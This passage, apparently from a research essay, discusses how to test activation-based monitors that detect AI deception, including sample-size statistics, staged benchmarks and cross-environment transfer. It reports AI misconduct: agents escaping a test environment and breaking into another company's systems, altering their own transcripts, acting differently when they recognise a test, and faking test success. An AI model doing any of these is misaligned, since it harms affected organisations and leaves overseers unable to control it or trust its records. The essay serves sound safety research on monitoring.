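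| Change in all scores | Detection | False alarms | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.995 |
| Up by 1 | 99% | 9% | 0.995 |
| Down by 1 | 61% | 0.04% | 0.995 |

A developer who looked only at the AUC-ROC would see no change. Steering would not reveal the problem either, because it doesn't measure how the scores of ordinary transcripts are distributed. The developer could reset the false-alarm rate using unlabelled transcripts from the new setting, if nearly all of them are honest, but would need confirmed examples of deception to measure the new detection rate.

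### Testing on whole environments

Before training the monitor, the developer should write down how deployment is likely to differ from the training data and collect transcripts for each difference. For the deception monitor, the transcripts might come from role-plays, business reports, multiple-choice tests, long software tasks and conversations in other languages. Listing these settings first prevents the developer from quietly dropping the ones where the monitor does badly. Training a model against its own monitor adds another difference, because it changes the model.

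The developer would then hold out one environment at a time, train on the others and test on the one left out. A random sample of held-out transcripts isn't enough, since it contains the same scenarios and formats as the training set. For example, the deception probes that averaged about 0.9 on held-out examples from their own data sets averaged 0.468 on the other data sets.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) uses this procedure with 29 data sets. The researchers trained each probe on 28 and tested it on the remaining one, with the threshold fixed at 0.5 and no adjustment for the new data. They could calculate an AUC-ROC for only seven data sets, because the others didn't contain both positive and negative examples. Each of the developer's environments should contain both kinds of example, since a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score on a data set that contained only deceptions.

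A monitor that transfers well from one data set to another may not transfer well in the opposite direction. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), researchers moved monitors for unsafe content to a new language model and a new data set at the same time, calibrating them only on the old data. The monitors scored 79.6 when moved from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, but 65.1 when moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat.

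To find out whether the causal justification adds anything, the developer needs a second monitor that uses only recorded activations. Both monitors should use the same training transcripts and the same method of setting the threshold. If the developer used 200 deceptive transcripts to choose the causal feature, the second monitor's training data should include those 200. A third monitor, built on random features, would show how well an arbitrary set of features can perform with that much data.

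Scoring the same transcripts with both monitors makes small samples more informative. Suppose an environment has 59 deceptive transcripts, and the causal monitor catches eight that the other monitor misses, while the other catches one that the causal monitor misses. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The developer should also compare false alarms, since a monitor can catch more deceptions by raising the alarm more often.

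The developer would also have to repeat the interventions in every environment. In each one, they would ablate the feature during deceptive runs, record how often the model becomes honest, and compare that with the result of removing other features with edits of the same size. If ablation stops 90% of deceptions in role-plays but only 20% in software tasks, the causal argument doesn't cover software tasks, even if the alarm works there. By recording the context of each run, the developer could also reweight the effects for a new mix of tasks, if the conditions for transporting an effect hold.

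A monitor's average detection rate across environments can hide a low rate in one of them. Suppose one monitor detects 95% of deceptions in four environments and 20% in the fifth, while another detects 78% in all five. The first has the higher average, 80%, but a developer who doesn't know where the model will deceive people has good reason to choose the second, because the first would miss most deceptions in the fifth environment.

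The lowest detection rate among the environments is the one most likely to reflect bad luck. If a monitor detects 90% of deceptions in every environment, and the developer tests it on 14 deceptions in each of ten environments, it has about a 36% chance of catching ten or fewer in at least one of them. The developer should therefore report the number of deceptions tested beside each rate, and collect more in the environment with the lowest rate before drawing conclusions about it.

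### How many deceptions a test needs

If a monitor's true detection rate is p, it catches all of n independent deceptions with probability pⁿ. The developer can rule out a rate of p or less, at 95% confidence, if there are no misses and pⁿ is at most 0.05. For rates of 80% and 95%, the smallest samples that meet this condition are

0.80¹⁴ = 0.044 and 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

If a safety monitor catches all 14 deceptions in a test, the result supports a detection rate above 80%. Supporting a rate above 95% takes 59 deceptions with no misses. If the monitor misses one, the test needs 22 deceptions to support the lower rate and 93 to support the higher one.

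These figures apply only to the environment that supplied the deceptions. Supporting a rate above 95% in each of five environments would take 295 deceptions, even if the monitor missed none. The deceptions must also be independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one scenario are closer to a single test, since a monitor that catches one will probably catch the rest. And the developer can't use the same deceptions to set the threshold, because it would then be easy to pick a threshold that catches them all.

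Showing that false alarms are rare takes larger samples but is still easier. If the monitor raises no false alarms on about 3,000 honest transcripts, that supports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A company with millions of users can collect that many transcripts in minutes, although someone has to check any that the monitor flags.

### Why confirmed deceptions are scarce

If one in 1,000 transcripts contained a deception, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 59 deceptions, assuming they recognised every one. Reading only the transcripts that the monitor flags would be much less work, but reviewers would never find a deception that the monitor missed, so its detection rate would look perfect.

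Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give two possible reasons why examples of deception are rare. Training may have made the model honest, or the model may deceive people only when it doesn't expect to be caught. The low count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind add that even an apparent deception can be hard to label. They are interested in strategic deception, where a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be following a learned rule. Researchers can check by changing what the model has been told about the listener and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This causal experiment on the prompt could make the labels more trustworthy for any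 kind of monitor.

Because real cases are so scarce, most tests use staged ones, and a monitor that detects a staged lie may be detecting fiction. In MASK, a benchmark for honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents who must answer the President's questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be likely to write prompts like MASK's, it very often named AI researchers.

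Staged scenes can also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. They think Gemini may have accepted the claim, in which case calling itself Qwen wasn't deceptive.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a reviewer with interpretability tools found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. If deceptive examples come from tests and honest ones from ordinary use, a monitor could learn to recognise tests rather than deception. Staging honest and deceptive versions of the same scenes removes that cue, though it doesn't make the scenes realistic.

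Other substitutes have different gaps:

- **Fine-tuned models.** Researchers can train a model to lie about a known fact, which gives them many examples. They still have to establish that the model believes the fact and isn't just repeating a trained response.
- **Written reasoning.** A model that writes out a plan to mislead someone provides a clear label. But if reviewers treat all other transcripts as honest, they mislabel every unspoken deception, which is the kind that most needs a monitor of activations.
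- **Misbehaviour in real tasks.** An agent's actions can contradict what it tells the user, for example if it alters a test and reports success. This is more realistic, but a mistake or a habit learned in training may explain it as well as an intention to deceive.

Developers can still use staged examples to rule out bad monitors, compare designs and find false alarms triggered by fiction. But staged examples can't establish the detection rate for a model that is trying to avoid detection, unless the developer assumes that the model's deceptions activate the feature in the same way as the staged ones.

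How well a monitor trained on one kind of example works on another depends on what it is meant to detect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to detect three concepts, using several kinds of conversation for each. The table shows the typical AUC-ROC when a probe trained on one kind of conversation classified the others.

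| Concept | Conversations written by language models | Conversations from existing data sets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies that could harm someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within a single kind of conversation, the probes learned all three concepts about equally fast, typically making half of their total improvement within 7 to 11 generated examples. The concepts differed mainly in how much training on one kind of conversation helped with the others. Deception wasn't among the concepts, but a developer could run the same check on staged deceptions. If training on role-plays doesn't help a probe recognise even staged insider trading, there is little reason to expect it to help in real deployment. In this study, transfer also looked easier on the generated conversations than on existing data.

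### Training with ten deceptions or fewer

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether plentiful negative examples can make up for a shortage of positives. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect spam emails and on Llama 3.3 70B to detect dishonest answers in MASK. They compared probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives with probes trained on the same few positives and all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). They also tested the spam probes on text messages, which they hadn't used for training.

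The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average result of the five best probes. Detection is the share of positives caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Test data | AUC-ROC, 1–10 positives | Detection, 1–10 positives | AUC-ROC, 50–150 positives | Detection, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
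| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were very scarce, and only on familiar data. On text messages, probes trained with the extra negatives caught fewer positives at the 1% false-alarm rate. Perhaps they had learned in more detail what ordinary emails look like, which doesn't help with texts. This is a reason to draw a monitor's honest examples from every environment instead of taking thousands from one.

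The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, raising detection by 10 points on average. With 10 or 20 times as many, the probes did worse, possibly because they were learning the style of the generated emails, some of which were nearly identical. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not consistently.

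These results are useful for training a monitor, but testing one is a separate problem. Half of each test set was positive, so the results don't reflect the lower precision a monitor would have when deception is rare. The researchers also had plenty of labelled positives to test on, which a developer with three confirmed deceptions wouldn't have. A probe trained on those three could be excellent, but the developer would still have to show that it caught 14 out of 14 others to support a detection rate above 80% in a single environment. And if Smith and colleagues are right about MASK, its dishonest answers may not be strategic deceptions.

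### How far developers rely on activations

Companies already use monitors that read activations, mostly alongside other safeguards. Google's Gemini probes, for example, look for harmful requests from users, which are easier to collect and label than examples of a model being deceptive.

OpenAI has emphasised monitoring what models write. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Henry found no mention of activations in OpenAI's report or in another by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, though OpenAI may use activation monitors without having discussed them there. The agents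 had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a reason not to rely on written records alone.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team considers monitoring activations increasingly urgent, because outputs may reveal fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

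Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. One language model turns an activation h into a written description z, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

so the description has to preserve information about the activation. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true. The researchers found that descriptions were usually right about the general theme but could invent details, such as a particular king in a text that mentions only a dynasty.

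The researchers also tested whether a description identified something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This supports the premise that the output depends on what the description refers to, but only for one poem.

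Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release, partly to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested but didn't say so. The model's beliefs can't be observed, so nobody can check such a reading directly. Instead, the researchers confirmed that these signs appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the readings reflect real differences between groups of transcripts, but it doesn't establish the detection rate or false-alarm rate on individual transcripts.

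Writing a new description of each activation avoids relying on a fixed label such as "deception", which may be wrong for new text. However, the models that write the descriptions learned from text resembling ordinary training data, so they could make more mistakes on a long software task. Someone also has to decide which descriptions count as evidence of deception and should trigger an alarm. The developer would need to measure errors in both the descriptions and these decisions in each environment.
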